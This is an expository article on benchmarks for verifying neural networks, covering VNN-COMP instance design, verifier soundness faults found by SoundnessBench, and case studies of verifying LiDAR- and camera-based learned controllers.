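In VNN-COMP, a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023 in which the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers, and no participant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

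Designers can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the answer first and then constructing a network or system to match. They can also choose how hard the instance should be.

### Logic formulas as networks

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, takes its known answers from the satisfiability of 3-SAT formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three entries that are variables or negated variables. A clause is true if at least one of its entries is true, and the formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 random formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, with 2 to 100 variables. Ordinary SAT solvers find the correct answer for formulas of this size in a fraction of a second.

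Each formula becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network has one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true, and each input can take any value in between. Consider the formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*)", which is shorter than the real ones and true when exactly one variable is true. The following neurons encode it:

- ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if the first clause is false and 0 if it is true.
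- ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) does the same for the second clause.
- ReLU(*a*) and ReLU(2*a* − 1) have a difference of 0 if *a* is exactly 0 or 1, and a positive difference in between. Two more neurons do the same for *b*.

The output *y*₁ is 1 minus the two clause neurons, and *y*₂ is the sum of the two differences. A counterexample is an input with *y*₁ ≥ 1 and *y*₂ ≤ 0.

| *a* | *b* | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | Counterexample? |
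|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, the first clause is false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No, the second clause is false |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | No, the inputs are not 0 or 1 |

A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The last row shows why *y*₂ is necessary. With three entries per clause, setting every variable to 0.5 makes each clause's entries add up to 1.5, so no clause neuron activates. Without *y*₂, even an unsatisfiable formula would then appear satisfied.

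The same networks can also test general software verifiers, which check a network's program code and take rounding into account. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) includes 96 of these networks, half safe and half unsafe, in a benchmark for such verifiers.

### Why verification is NP-complete

Manino's encoding follows a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) cites for the hardness of verification. The encoding needs only *c* + 2*v* hidden neurons for a 3-SAT formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also decide every 3-SAT formula quickly, which no known algorithm can do. One hidden layer is enough for this argument, so the worst case does not require deep networks.

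That makes the problem at least as hard as 3-SAT. It is also no harder, because anyone who knows which neurons are on and off in a counterexample can quickly confirm that one exists. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that fixing the on/off pattern reduces the whole network to a single linear formula, which is easy to check. The NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Showing that there is none may require ruling out a huge number of patterns.

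The 2026 results reflect this difference. Two tools, NNV and n2v, found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100. The other three did as well as NeuralSAT, even though its search method comes from SAT solvers and might have given it an advantage.

### Clauses per variable

SAT ReLU has between one and five clauses per variable, and this ratio strongly affects how hard a random formula is. Each clause rules out an eighth of all assignments. With 100 variables and 100 clauses, about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> assignments survive on average, and a search soon finds one. With far more clauses, contradictions appear after a few choices, and the search ends early as well. The hardest formulas lie in between, at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where large random formulas switch from almost always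 satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. (The half-trained Racetrack networks were hardest to analyse for a different reason, the variance of their runs.)

The ratio can also be a confounder. If a generator draws random formulas, most of the unsatisfiable ones will have many clauses per variable and most of the satisfiable ones few. If a tool then does poorly on proofs, the cause might be the larger networks. Ladner and colleagues do not group running times by ratio, so their results can't separate the effect of network size from that of needing a proof. A designer could instead keep the ratio near 4.3, where both answers are common, and increase only the number of variables.

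### A threshold in the wrong place

SuperSimple, the deliberately basic verifier from VNN-COMP, earned credit for 31 proofs on SAT ReLU. These proofs are suspicious because a correct tool of this kind should return "unknown" almost every time. SuperSimple never splits a problem into cases and only bounds each neuron's output with straight lines. The line *a* is an upper bound for ReLU(2*a* − 1) between 0 and 1, so these bounds allow *y*₂ to be 0 even when *a* is 0.5. They therefore cannot rule out the input with 0.5 everywhere as a counterexample, whatever the formula.

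SuperSimple also gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark, its only wrong answers in the regular track. The published totals do not show whether they were false proofs or invalid counterexamples. Rounding is a plausible cause of false proofs. The computed lower bound for *y*₂ is 0, exactly the threshold, so a tiny error can push it above 0 and make the property look proved.

With the weights in the example, changing the thresholds to *y*₁ ≥ 0.5 and *y*₂ ≤ 0.1 would solve this problem without changing any correct answer. If the inputs are that close to 0 and 1, a false clause still keeps *y*₁ at 0.1 or below. The case also shows that faulty reasoning can produce a correct answer, so it helps to have many instances of both kinds. As of 2026, the organizers did not use the known answers for scoring, but they plan to explore doing so.

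### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers claim to prove false properties. Zhou and colleagues start with random inputs and random labels. Each input has a box of permitted changes around it, and the property is that the network gives every point in the box the input's label. For half of the inputs, they choose a random point near a corner of the box and train the network to mislabel it. The property is then false for those inputs, and the chosen point is a known counterexample.

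A verifier that finds the counterexample at once never gets as far as attempting a proof. Most tools begin with a quick attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point and repeatedly moves in the direction that most favours a wrong label. The counterexample therefore has to be hard to find, which conflicts with the aim of making the network wrong at that point. Two techniques make it possible:

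- Training stops pushing once the wrong label's score leads by 0.01. A larger lead would create a slope that attacks could follow.
- The network trains against the last 300 attacks on each input, because defending against only the latest one tends to reopen older weaknesses. When the researchers used only the latest attack, they got no hidden counterexamples at all.

They then attacked each finished network with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each with 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In one of the networks, the mislabelled points were on average 0.00026 away from a correctly labelled one, in a box that extends 0.5 in each direction. A cube extending 0.00026 in each direction would fill about one part in 10<sup>82</sup> of the 25-dimensional box, so random sampling has practically no chance of hitting it.

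### The faults it exposed

The hidden counterexamples exposed false proofs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but neither could read the transformer networks on which the 2023 version failed.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside. Both tools use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and silently gave wrong bounds when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed this. Comparing the two tools' answers would not have revealed the fault, because they shared it. Agreement between tools is therefore weaker evidence when they use the same code.

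Marabou's false proofs were for transformers and a network with tanh neurons. Its developers suspect that the fault lies in its connection to an external optimisation program, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remains unknown.

SoundnessBench also measures how sensitive its test is by planting faults in two verifiers. Shrinking the verifiers' bounds, which in effect ignores some possible values, produced no false proofs until the shrinkage reached between 26% and 50%, depending on the network. Randomly discarding subproblems produced none until the discarded share reached 38% to 45%. A tool that skipped a third of its subproblems could therefore have passed on these networks. A clean result on SoundnessBench is good evidence against gross errors but weak evidence against subtle ones.

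Hidden counterexamples also become easier to find as attacks improve. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 competition instances and vibecheck in 39, while no other tool found more than 14. α,β-CROWN's team proposed the benchmark and may know best how to search it, but vibecheck's result suggests that this knowledge was not decisive. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against each new attack.

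Developers should also not know that every property is false. The original collection mixes in 260 ordinary instances for this reason. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, all instances in that year's version had counterexamples, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version seems to be mixed again, because five tools each proved 14 properties and no tool refuted them.

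The ordinary instances have no guaranteed answer, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) addresses this with VeriStress-GT, which generates provably robust networks, so any violation reported on these instances is an error. Users can also adjust the difficulty.

### Working backwards from the best policy

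None of these networks makes decisions over time. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) construct whole control systems whose best policy they know in advance. They choose the lowest achievable cost first and compute a system to match, whereas an engineer normally knows how a system moves and searches for the policy with the lowest cost.

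The next state is *f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)*a* plus Gaussian noise, where *s* is the state and *a* the action. The function *f*, called the drift, describes how the system moves without control. The designer chooses *g*, the noise, a cost per step *q*(*s*) + *ρ*(*a*), a discount factor *γ* that reduces the weight of later costs, and a function *V*\*(*s*) for the lowest expected total cost from each state. For a given drift, there must then be a policy π\* that meets two conditions in every state:

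- At the action *a* = π\*(*s*), the derivative of *ρ*(*a*) + *γ*E[*V*\*(next state)] with respect to *a* is zero.
- *V*\*(*s*) equals *q*(*s*) + *ρ*(π\*(*s*)) + *γ*E[*V*\*(next state)].

The cost and value functions also have to be smooth, *ρ* has to curve upwards, and *V*\* must not grow too fast. A zero derivative guarantees a minimum in the quadratic case, which Ibrahim and colleagues use for all their benchmarks, but not in every case.

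Suppose *s* is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane and the next state is *f*(*s*) + *a* plus noise. The designer chooses a cost of 1.8*s*² + *a*² per step, a discount factor of 0.8, and *V*\*(*s*) = 5*s*² plus a constant for the noise. The conditions then require *f*(*s*)² = 4*s*², and *f*(*s*) = 2*s* is one solution. Without control, the vehicle's distance doubles at every step. The best action is −1.6*s*, which leaves 0.4*s*. The costs add up as required:

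1.8*s*² + (1.6*s*)² + 0.8 × 5 × (0.4*s*)² = 5*s*²

With several state variables, the equivalent equation fixes only the length of the drift, measured in a certain way, and not its direction. Ibrahim and colleagues rotate the drift by an angle that depends on the state. This makes the system non-linear, but *V*\* stays the same and the best action still has an explicit formula.

### One system, many instances

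They turn this into two benchmark families. One resembles a robot arm with *n* joints and 2*n* state variables. The other resembles one or more vehicles that can be unstable without control and whose controls act on speed with an adjustable delay. Other parameters set the noise, the strength of the non-linear coupling and the strength of the controls, *p*. Before releasing an instance, the generator checks both conditions numerically on a grid of states and simulates the best policy to confirm that the system does not diverge.

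The resemblance to real machines is loose. The formula determines the whole drift, including how the arm's angles change. Ibrahim and colleagues also state the ordinary rule that an angle changes at the rate of its angular velocity, but it is hard to see how the arm can obey both.

Each value of *p* also needs a new drift, so changing *p* changes more than the strength of the controls. In the lane example, halving that strength while keeping the costs and *V*\* changes the drift from 2*s* to about 1.26*s*, which makes the vehicle easier to stabilise. Ibrahim and colleagues treat weak controls as harder in their difficulty index, but the trained policies fell further behind the optimum as the controls became stronger. The change in drift may help explain this result, which the researchers attribute to greater sensitivity to small errors.

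Their experiments show the value of knowing the optimum. Five standard training algorithms all stayed far from it. The best average result in any setting, by PPO on the vehicle family, cost about 17 times the optimum. On Safety-Gymnasium, where nobody knows the optimum, a ranking could have made the same algorithm look successful. (PPO also had more training steps there than some of its competitors.)

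A known best policy comes without a safety property, so a designer would have to add one to make a verification instance. In the lane example without noise, the property could be that every vehicle starting within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre. The best policy satisfies this, as does any network whose output differs from −1.6*s* by at most 0.6 in that range, because the next distance is at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 metre. A network that outputs −0.9 at *s* = 1 violates it by sending the vehicle to 1.1 metres. A designer could therefore build closed-loop instances where the property is known to hold and others where it is known to fail. With Gaussian noise, the property would have to be a bound on a probability.

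### Rewriting a network to make it harder

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes the network in an existing instance harder to verify without changing what the network computes. It exploits neurons that are always on or always off for the permitted inputs, which a verifier can treat as linear instead of splitting into two cases.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*x* + 2) for *x* between −1 and 1. It is always on, so a verifier can replace it with *x* + 2. Since *x* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), a designer can also write the neuron as

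ReLU(ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) + 2)

The output is unchanged for every *x*, but the network now has two neurons that can be on or off. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately with straight lines can establish only that their difference at *x* = 0 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, although the true difference is 0.

This avoids the retraining that confounded the scaling studies on Racetrack and Blocksworld. The generator GDVB, by contrast, requires retraining. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), GDVB generates 38 networks with different numbers of layers and neurons from one digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The new networks need different weights, so their behaviour can change along with their size.

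In 2026 the ReluSplitter benchmark had 120 instances, some of which used the original networks for comparison. Rewriting the networks made proofs harder but didn't change which inputs were counterexamples. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples that the best tools found, but only 28 of their 96 proofs.

The method makes instances harder for tools that split neurons into cases. Tools that split the input range may be less affected, especially on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. A tool that detected the added pairs could also remove them before starting verification. ThanhVu Nguyen also co-develops NeuralSAT, but there is no sign that the benchmark favours it. NeuralSAT solved 108 of the 120 instances, while α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all of them.

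### Networks with a chosen number of linear functions

James Ferlez proposed a benchmark of Two-Level Lattice networks for VNN-COMP. Each network computes *N* linear functions of two inputs, takes the smallest value in each of *M* groups, and outputs the largest of these. The property to verify compares this output with a random threshold. The benchmark sets *N* = *M* and raises both from 8 to 64 in steps of 8, with 30 random networks of each size. The time budget determines how many of these networks enter the competition, and 32 did in 2026.

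From the smallest networks to the largest, the number of linear functions grows eightfold, while the number of weights rises from about 17,000 to 67 million. Most of these weights are zero. They exist because Ferlez had to express the minimum and maximum operations as ordinary ReLU layers that all tools could read. A designer who reports only the number of weights would therefore greatly exaggerate the function's complexity.

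Because there are only two inputs, tools that search the input range have an advantage. SobolBox, which samples inputs and cannot prove anything rigorously, matched the agreed answer on all 32 instances. n2v found all 12 counterexamples but proved none of the other 20 properties. Adding inputs would reduce the advantage of searching. Ferlez wanted to compare general verifiers with specialised algorithms that exploit the lattice structure. These algorithms could also supply reference answers for instances too large for general tools.

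### Choosing instances by running time

Other designers keep trained networks as they are and select instances by difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen, who also wrote SuperSimple, did this for a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. For each of six networks, he then drew two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that α,β-CROWN could not solve.

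This gives a wide range of difficulty, but the share of solved instances no longer reflects typical performance. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 properties but only 63% of the 60 instances in the competition. The selection is also biased against α,β-CROWN, since Kaulen chose 18 of the instances because it had failed on them. Those 18 might have been no harder than the rest for a tool with different strengths. α,β-CROWN still came first with 38 solved instances, ahead of vibecheck with 33. Using several tools to measure difficulty, as Autoscale does for planning tasks, would reduce the bias.

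Filters are a simpler way to remove easy instances, and they affect tools differently:

| Benchmark | What the designers removed or avoided | Result for SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | Images that the basic bounding method CROWN can verify | No proofs, while α,β-CROWN had 127 and 139 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | Input ranges in which simple PGD finds a counterexample | No counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN had 6 |
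| ViT | Both kinds of easy instance | No listed result |

SuperSimple relies on CROWN and PGD, so these results follow largely from the filters. The α,β-CROWN team designed the image benchmarks and removed the instances that its own basic method can prove, leaving those where its more advanced techniques matter. Other tools get no credit for the removed images, which many of them could have handled, so the gaps between tools look larger than they would on a random sample. For CIFAR-100, but not for ViT, the team kept about 18% of instances with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools.

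### A simple tool as a yardstick

Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to find out which benchmarks have become too easy. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then an optimised version of CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these fail. In 2026 it solved 1,551 regular instances. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The competition therefore now distinguishes between tools mostly on instances that need a proof.

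The table compares how many instances SuperSimple and the best tool each solved on seven benchmarks. The last column gives the number of tools that solved at least 95% as many instances as the best tool.

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | Best tool | Tools close to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 149 | 150 | 7 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 147 | 152 | 7 |
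| ACAS Xu | 186 | 92 | 186 | 9 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15 | 60 | 9 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 52 | 120 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 160 | 2 |
| Certified training | 60 | 11 | 38 | 1 |

The best tool's lead over SuperSimple in instances solved is the number of instances where going beyond basic techniques helps. On MalBeWare that number is one, so the benchmark tests little beyond basic techniques. The instances that the best tool could not solve show how much room is left for progress. The certified-training benchmark has 22 of these, and ReluSplitter has none.

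SuperSimple solved only a quarter of the LinearizeNN instances, which makes the benchmark look hard, but nine tools solved all of them. Organizers therefore need the last column as well as SuperSimple's results. SuperSimple also uses the same library as α,β-CROWN, so "easy" here means easy for that approach. Adding a second reference tool based on a different technique, such as splitting the input range, would make the measure fairer.

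### From synthetic networks to trained policies

A verifier fault that a synthetic instance exposes also matters for real policies. The networks in SoundnessBench had learned random labels, but the error they exposed in auto_LiRPA affected average pooling, which is common in networks that process images. The same error could have produced a false proof about a car that steers by camera.

Running times carry over much less to trained networks. SAT ReLU is difficult because of logical contradictions deliberately written into the weights, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce these. NeuralSAT solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances but none of the 80 LSNC-ReLU instances, which use a trained quadrotor controller. It did, however, solve all 12 cersyve instances. A synthetic family that varies only the number of neurons or clauses also cannot reproduce the effect of training,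 which distinguished ARCH-COMP's two navigation controllers from each other.

ReluSplitter comes closest to closing the gap because it starts from trained networks. A designer could apply it repeatedly to an ARCH-COMP controller, adding more unstable neurons each time. Apart from rounding, every version would behave exactly like the original. The results would show how quickly looseness in the bounds accumulates when a verifier has to pass through the same network 50 or 500 times.

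## Case studies on realistic systems

The controllers in ARCH-COMP read exact positions and speeds. A real vehicle must estimate these from laser scans or camera images, and its sensors sometimes give false readings. Several research groups have tried to verify learned controllers that depend on such sensors. One group also drove its controllers on a physical car, which shows how well a proof about the model applies to a real vehicle.

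### A racing car with a laser scanner

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through a square of hallways. The car's LiDAR scanner sends out laser rays and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. Ten times per second, the network turns these distances into a steering angle of at most 15 degrees to either side. The throttle stays constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

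In each instance, the car starts somewhere in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of a hallway and drives for seven seconds, making 70 decisions. This takes it round a corner and roughly to the middle of the next hallway. The property to verify is that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall.

Four state variables (two for position, plus speed and heading) describe the motion, as many as in ARCH-COMP's docking problem. Most of the difficulty comes from the sensor. If a wall is *d* metres away and a ray meets it at an angle α from the perpendicular, the reading is

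*d* / cos α

If a wall is half a metre away, a ray pointing straight at it reads 0.5 metres, and turning the car by one degree changes this by less than a tenth of a millimetre. A ray 80 degrees from that direction reads 2.88 metres, and the same turn can raise the reading to 3.20 metres. A small uncertainty about the car's heading can therefore cause a large uncertainty about the network's inputs. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility as a separate path.

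Ivanov and colleagues therefore cut the starting range into strips and verified each strip separately. In a narrow strip, the readings and the resulting steering angles stay close together, so the computed sets grow more slowly. They began with strips of 0.5 cm, which makes 40 instances per network. If the proof failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm, and gave up on a network after ten hours at the finest setting.

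They varied the number of LiDAR rays, the size of the two hidden layers, and the training algorithm (DDPG or the newer TD3). They used Verisig, the only tool in which they could express the LiDAR model.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Rays | Networks verified | Strip width | Seconds per strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | about 4,120 |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
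| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 4,731 to 8,641 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 (the tool crashed on the third) | 0.5 cm | 3,760 to 5,954 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 network, except for 2 of 100 strips | 0.2 cm | 11,915 |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 or 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

At 41 rays, the 100 strips take about two weeks of processor time in total, although they can run in parallel. A full scan has 1,081 rays. The limit of about 40 rays is based on very few networks, because Ivanov and colleagues trained only one for each setup above 21 rays.

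Network size was a poor predictor of verification difficulty. The larger TD3 networks tended to be quicker to verify than the smaller ones, probably because they led to fewer paths. The training algorithm had more effect than size, as it did for ARCH-COMP's two navigation controllers.

Only 5% to 12% of the time went into analysing the network. The rest went into the car's motion and above all the LiDAR model. A verifier that analysed the network instantly would therefore save at most 12% of the time, however well it did in VNN-COMP. (Tighter bounds on the steering angle could save more, since they might permit wider strips.)

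### Verified networks in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then put the 12 networks with 21 rays on the physical car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The real hallway had reflective surfaces, and when one deflects a ray, the scanner reports open space where there is a wall. Each network drove ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. The table shows the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

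| Networks | Surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

When the surfaces were covered, verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the others in 45 of 50, which is practically the same rate. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour in these runs, but their counts support only the weaker claim that the LiDAR model was accurate enough for nearly all the networks to drive well, whether or not they were verified.

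In the unmodified hallway, verified networks were safe in 67% of runs and unverified networks in 58%. This small advantage comes from the training algorithm, since TD3 networks were easier to verify and more robust. Among the DDPG networks, the two verified ones crashed in 18 of 20 runs and did worse than the four unverified ones. Two networks are too few to suggest that verification does harm, but they show that a verified controller can crash in almost every run.

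Each proof assumes that every ray returns the distance to the nearest wall. The reflections broke that assumption, so none of these crashes contradicts a proof.

### Putting the faults into the model

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, but could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. The later paper *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* simulates one of the 64-neuron DDPG designs with three missing rays, five missing rays, or one of two levels of random noise. A benchmark family could likewise make the number of missing rays a parameter.

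In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) learned the faults from the real scans of the 2019 study. Their model first computes the ideal scan for the car's position. A classifier then marks the rays that a surface would probably deflect there, and the model sets these to the maximum range. They chose a classifier because a network that generated the distances directly would be continuous, so it would also produce in-between readings that never occur, and the verifier would have to cover them all.

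Waite and colleagues added a second network that tries to restore the ideal scan, and verified that with it the car drives safely under the modelled faults. The proof covers much more of what went wrong in 2019, but it still depends on how well the classifier predicts reflections, and a building with different surfaces would need new recordings.

A third approach needs no sensor model. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a network's estimate of the car's state is from the truth and gives the verifier a bound on that error. The bound comes from conformal prediction, which in its simplest form sorts recorded errors and uses one of the largest as the bound. With 99 recordings, a new error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded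 error, provided conditions stay the same.

The bound has to hold at every time step of a drive. The simplest way to ensure this is to require higher confidence at each step. For 95% confidence over 70 steps, each step needs about 99.93%, which requires at least 1,399 recorded drives. Geng and colleagues instead compute separate bounds for different regions of the state space, because LiDAR errors depend on the car's position and heading. Their reachable sets were much smaller than those from an earlier method based on time. However, a conventional controller steers their racing car, so the result concerns learned perception, not a learned policy.

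### A generator in place of the camera

An engineer can write down a formula for a LiDAR ray, but nobody can list in advance all the pixel patterns that look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a second network to produce the images.

Their controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway using a camera on its wing. It receives 8 by 16 grey pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74*p* − 0.44θ. The verification works as follows:

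1. A generative adversarial network learns from 10,000 images to draw the runway for any given *p* and θ. Two further inputs, called latent variables, account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a painted dash is visible.
2. Katz and colleagues train a simpler ReLU network to imitate this generator and connect it to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
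3. They divide the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can produce in each.
4. From these ranges and the equations of motion, they work out which cells the aircraft can reach next.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it is near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The result remained inconclusive for some cells near the edge, in which the aircraft points away from the centre and probably has no time to turn.

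### What the proof guarantees for a real camera

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if, at every step, the controller sees an image that the generator can produce for the current state with latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. They excluded values closer to −1 and 1 because these often gave flawed images. The training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Strictly speaking, the proof guarantees nothing about a real camera, because real images can differ from the simulator's, and the simulator's from the generator's.

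The proof would carry over even if the images were not identical. Its later steps use only the range of steering angles in each cell, so it also covers any camera whose images always lead to a steering angle within that range, provided the aircraft moves as the equations assume. An engineer could test the steering condition on recorded images, but a finite set of recordings would give only statistical evidence.

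Katz and colleagues instead measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. Their generator did much better on this measure than an alternative that left out parts of the centre line. But a small difference in pixels can cause a large difference in steering, so the measure is only indirect evidence of safety.

Conditions outside the training images matter too. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compares a vision-based taxiing controller with an ideal one that knows the exact state. With the vision-based controller, the aircraft could leave the runway from many more starting states, and the number depended strongly on how far along the runway it started. Katz and colleagues omit this distance from their state and leave its effects to the latent variables.

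Other researchers replaced the images with error probabilities. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models TaxiNet, the perception network of an experimental Boeing taxiing system, as part of a Markov chain. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) refines this by modelling bright and dark images separately. Suppose the network errs on 1% of bright images and 19% of dark ones, and half of all drives take place entirely in the dark and the rest entirely in bright light. A single model with the average error rate of 10% gives a 0.1% chance of three errors in a row. The true chance is about 0.34%, because the errors cluster in the dark drives.

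### LinearizeNN

The VNN-COMP benchmark LinearizeNN uses the combined network of generator and controller. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) already includes it. Its proposers had approximated the network with a set of linear functions, each valid for a small region of inputs. Every instance asks whether the network's output *y* stays close to one of these functions throughout its region:

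*Ax* + *b* + *l* ≤ *y* ≤ *Ax* + *b* + *u*

Here *x* contains the two state variables and two latent variables, *A* and *b* define the linear function, and *l* and *u* are the permitted deviations. A proof lets a closed-loop verifier replace the network with the linear function plus a margin, but it does not show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

LinearizeNN comes from a realistic application, but nine tools solved all 60 of its instances in 2026. The generator reduces 128 pixels to four inputs, which removes much of what makes camera-based systems difficult to verify. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a tool can handle image-based control.

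### From a runway to a road

A street scene is harder to imitate than a runway. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares several image generators that stand in for a camera, using a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. The taxiing generator scored about 0.85 on images not used in its training, while two earlier generators for an emergency braking task scored only 0.45 and 0.49.

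Akinwande and colleagues' own stand-in, a "world model", reached 0.71 and 0.82 on the braking task with far fewer parameters. Its latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. They trained it on simulated images and stress that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera.

In the braking task, a car starts up to 60 metres from an obstacle at up to 30 metres per second and has to stop in time. The starting states are divided into 10,000 cells. The first row of the table gives the results of *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), which introduced the benchmark.

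| Images and method | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 2024 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

We can learn little about the controller from most of the refuted cells. Under full braking, this car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs *v*²/15.86 metres to stop from speed *v*. By that formula, a crash is unavoidable in almost a third of the starting set, and the refuted cells make up about 35% of the set. A benchmark should report unavoidable failures separately from those a better controller could avoid, as the comparison with the optimum did in Racetrack's noise test.

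The colour result also required a change to the controller. The published version estimates distance with an attention network, which verifiers handle badly, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional one. Within about ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network but only ten with an attention network of the published size. The attention network's average error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional one. A benchmark limited to networks that are easy to verify may therefore exclude the most accurate ones.

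### Learned policies for computer systems

Sensors are less of a problem when a policy runs inside a computer system, because its inputs are a few measurements that experts have selected. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) used this advantage in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, where they checked three published systems with their tool whiRL: Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet; Pensieve, which selects the resolution of streamed video; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster.

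Eliyahu and colleagues chose properties for situations in which the right decision is obvious. For example, if the network is fast and loses no data, Aurora should eventually send more. They translated each situation into ranges for the policy's inputs. "Fast" meant a delay within 1% of the lowest observed so far. They call such constants "fairly ad hoc", and a proof for the 1% range does not cover a delay 2% above the lowest.

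whiRL uses bounded model checking. To refute "eventually", it looks for a loop of states in which the desired action never happens. Pensieve's inputs include the number of video segments left, so its states never repeat, and whiRL instead looks for a fixed number of bad decisions in a row.

| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Good conditions: eventually change the rate | No violation up to 10 steps |
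| Aurora | Good conditions: eventually raise the rate | Violated, with a loop of 2 steps |
| Aurora | Heavy data loss: lower the rate at once | Violated |
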